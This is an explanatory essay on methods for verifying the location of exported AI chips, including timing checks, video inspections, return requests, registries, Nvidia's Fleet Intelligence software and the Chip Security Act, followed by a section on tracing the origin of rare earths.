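A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away. It is usually much closer, because cables seldom run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, just across the border from a landmark server in Singapore. If it replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometers and can't be in China, since Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away. If it replies in 30 milliseconds, it could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, so it might be in Hong Kong, or in Johor on a slow connection. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip was diverted. The landmark should send many requests and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay.

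The landmarks also have to be close enough to the chip to show which country it is in. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds could be on either side of the border. Reply times also can't distinguish an approved data center from a warehouse across the street.

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips. Grunewald's proposed audits would cost about $2.50 per chip, so timing is not obviously cheaper. But a landmark can check every chip daily, while an auditor might visit a site once or twice a year and look at a sample.

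The method works only on chips that are powered and connected to a network, so it would not suit a government data center that keeps its machines disconnected from outside networks. Someone who controls the network or a landmark may also be able to distort the timing, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine the method with other checks.

### Cameras and return requests

Two of those other checks use video. In a remote video inspection, fixed cameras film the server racks. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, which would film anyone who interfered with it. In a video walkthrough, a data center employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular rack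 or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied.

AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Unpredictable instructions make a fake harder to prepare. Each camera can also hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, but the certificate doesn't prove that the servers in front of the camera are genuine.

In the third method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owners would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere it should not be. BIS would check the chips and return them.

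| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Can it check chips in storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Only where there are cameras |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Yes |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Yes |
| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive | No |

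Avellar and Grunewald assigned the ratings in the two middle columns. They class return requests and delay-based checks as novel, meaning export officials do not use them yet, so the "high" ratings for these methods are judgments about how they should perform.

Return requests have a large advantage over a visit because they can be drawn from a company's whole inventory and so cover all its data centers at once. Fifty-nine such requests would probably reveal a 5 percent loss, even if every missing chip came from the same site.

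Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would barely notice the disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 GPUs found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a company with 16,000 chips would replace about 72 a year, and 59 return requests would nearly double that work. The total is still under 1 percent of its chips, so the burden seems tolerable, but 59 requests is more than the "small fraction" of existing replacements that they predict.

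That study covered the older A100 and H100. In a GB300 rack, four GPUs share a liquid-cooled tray with other processors, so a request for one chip would probably take four out of service. The receiving offices would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a counterfeit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### A registry of chips and owners

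All of these methods depend on a list of which chips should be where. The cloud company in the earlier example received 800 accelerators, eventually installed 760 and sold the other 40 in their crates. A location check would get 760 replies, all from the right place, and without a list nothing would appear to be missing. A registry that assigned 800 chips to the site would show that 40 had never replied.

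A chip that doesn't respond may be broken or waiting for power, so a missing response doesn't prove diversion. But BIS would know which 40 serial numbers to ask for. Return requests can't work without a list of serial numbers, and a camera inspector needs one to know which labels to look for.

No government has a registry like this for AI chips. Nvidia knows the identity of every chip it makes, server builders know which chips went into which machine, and owners know whom they sold to. Combining these records would require help from foreign resellers and perhaps from their governments. The monthly reports that BIS began to require in November 2026 would be an obvious starting point if they had to include serial numbers.

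A registry also needs constant updating. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, repairs alone would change about 4,500 entries a year for every million chips, and each unrecorded change could look like a missing chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing competition between states over advanced AI, treats adding geolocation to chip firmware as a well-defined technical task. It places enforcing controls and confirming that owners have scrapped obsolete chips among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. That division seems right, because an accurate registry depends on thousands of companies continuing to report honestly, while a timing check needs some code and servers.

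### Nvidia's tracking software

In May 2025 Nvidia was saying publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, a Reuters report in the Bangkok Post. The report cited two sources who said Google was already tracking the location of chips in its own data centers. Later that year Nvidia introduced software that can do something similar for its customers.

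The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small program on their servers that sends data about the GPUs to an online service. Nvidia says the software can be used to keep an inventory, watch for faults, and confirm cryptographically that the GPUs are genuine. This last function, attestation, works on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the software can list them but can't verify them in the same way.

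On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, mainly rent out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they would use the software to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

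TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the audits would establish location. Attestation proves that a chip is genuine but does not show where it is. Timed replies to Nvidia's servers, a technique the company has confirmed it is developing, would be fairly strong evidence of location, while a label that the customer assigns to a group of servers would only record what the customer claims.

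Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 chips in one purchase listed in Epoch AI's smuggling study. Installation is optional, and customers who want to hide where their chips are would be unlikely to choose it.

A customer can leave the Fleet Intelligence program off any servers it means to divert. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's report that the tool "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory." On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Fleet Intelligence could have revealed such a diversion only if someone had compared the servers reporting from Malaysia with the full list of those shipped there.

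TechCrunch also reported that the software does not give data directly to Nvidia, although Nvidia runs the service that receives it. Perhaps the customer controls who can see the data. If so, auditors will depend on the customer for access, and Nvidia might not notice when a server stops reporting.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group sponsored a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China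 export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to keep the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland's sources said the act had changed little in the negotiations. Congress had not voted on the final bill as of early December, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

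The most detailed recent wording is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
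- regular statements from a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary, or from another entity the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks through a landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could comply with the measure without requiring any location checks, although news reports often describe it as a tracking mandate. The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. This flexibility has some merit, since weekly checks on an American cloud company with a good record may waste effort. It also means the law's effect will depend mostly on the regulations.

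In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the version that the House committee approved in March. Rehman objects that it allows a year to require mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill, that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, and that keeping a record of each chip's location and user is optional. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the wording supports all three points. The optional record is the most serious problem, because a location check can't reveal a chip that never responds unless there is a list of chips to check against.

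Another requirement seems to have weakened between March and June. Under the committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, the regulations must require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's June wording, the regulations "may" require this. Without such reports, BIS might never learn that a check had failed.

The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips already installed abroad until they moved, although the department could separately verify their location and add them to its record. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, companies may not need any mechanism until December 2027.

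*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office estimate, puts the bill's cost to the government at $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more employees at BIS. The estimate leaves out most of what companies would spend on the mechanisms, because budget law does not count export license conditions as a mandate on business.

### Objections to tracking chips

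The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology isn't ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). The working prototype and Google's reported practice had already made the claim of infeasibility doubtful. Newsroom America relays a November report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on customers makes the claim even harder to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has tried to verify the location of a million chips whose owners might not cooperate.

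Security is a more serious concern, because any function that answers outside messages gives attackers a target. Foreign customers also fear that the United States could use the same channel to switch off their chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as purely observational, with no backdoor or kill switch, and has published the code that customers install, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Customers can inspect that code but not everything that runs on Nvidia's side.

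Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban because the amendment leaves the department's other powers intact. A customer worried about American intentions would have reason to want stronger wording.

A timing check raises little privacy concern because it reveals only which chip answered and roughly how far away it was. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use and temperatures, which an observer might use to work out when a company was training a large model. Regulators could avoid most of this problem by requiring only the identity and timing data. The amendment would also make the department explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

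The commercial objection is that customers will buy from someone else. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

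The satellite case shows that buyers respond to export rules, but it is only a rough parallel. The 1998 law put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, while a location check adds a condition to sales the government would otherwise allow. Huawei's growth inside China is also weak evidence about buyers elsewhere, because American controls and China's reluctance to admit Nvidia's chips both pushed Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers.

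Supporters argue that verification could increase sales. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) predicts that partner countries could receive larger and faster shipments if the United States could detect diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He was more worried about delays from the new license requirements and about rules that end up "vilifying an entire region."

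The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. A registry would give a US agency a list of the AI chips in another country's companies, universities and ministries. The host government could run the landmark servers and keep the list itself, but the United States would then have to trust what that government reported. A neutral body might satisfy both sides, though none exists for this purpose. For now, governments that want American chips will probably accept American checks, though those with a good alternative may not.

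### Tracing the origin of rare earths

Rare earths have no comparable location check because they carry no serial numbers and stop being separate items once a manufacturer uses them. Refiners mix material from several mines, and magnet makers melt metals from several refiners into one alloy. A serial number on the finished magnet doesn't show where its neodymium came from.

A buyer can sometimes establish where the material came from. This matters when Chinese neodymium reaches the United States in magnets from Japan or South Korea. It also matters to American defense contractors, because from January 1, 2027, US law will bar them, with some exceptions, from using neodymium magnets whose rare earths came from Chinese mines or refineries.

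Most tracing relies on batch records. Each company records which batches it bought, what it made from them and who received the product, and an auditor follows the records back to the mine. The auditor can also check whether the quantities add up. Suppose a magnet maker buys 100 tons of neodymium oxide from outside China, enough for roughly 290 tons of typical magnets. If the company had no earlier stock and sells 400 tons of magnets as free of Chinese material, at least about 110 tons of them are mislabeled.

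Laboratory tests can support the paperwork for some elements. Neodymium is the best candidate because one of its isotopes, neodymium-143, forms very slowly from the decay of samarium, so its ratio to neodymium-144 differs between deposits. Refining hardly changes this ratio, but blending material from different mines does. If one mine's ratio is 0.5110 and another's is 0.5124, an even mixture has a ratio of 0.5117, which might also be the ratio of a third mine. The test can therefore show that a sample did not come purely from the mine on its label, but it often cannot show where the sample did come from.

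The test doesn't work for yttrium, scandium or terbium because each has only one stable isotope, so there is no ratio to measure. A laboratory could look at trace impurities instead, but refining removes most of them, and the rest may reflect the refinery more than the mine.

China is better placed than foreign buyers to trace its rare earths. Since October 2024 it has required rare-earth companies to record the flow of their products in a government system. Those records could show how much yttrium oxide Chinese refiners sold to exporters and who the exporters' customers were. They would not show what an American customer did with the oxide. The best evidence of that remains the customer's own stock and production records.
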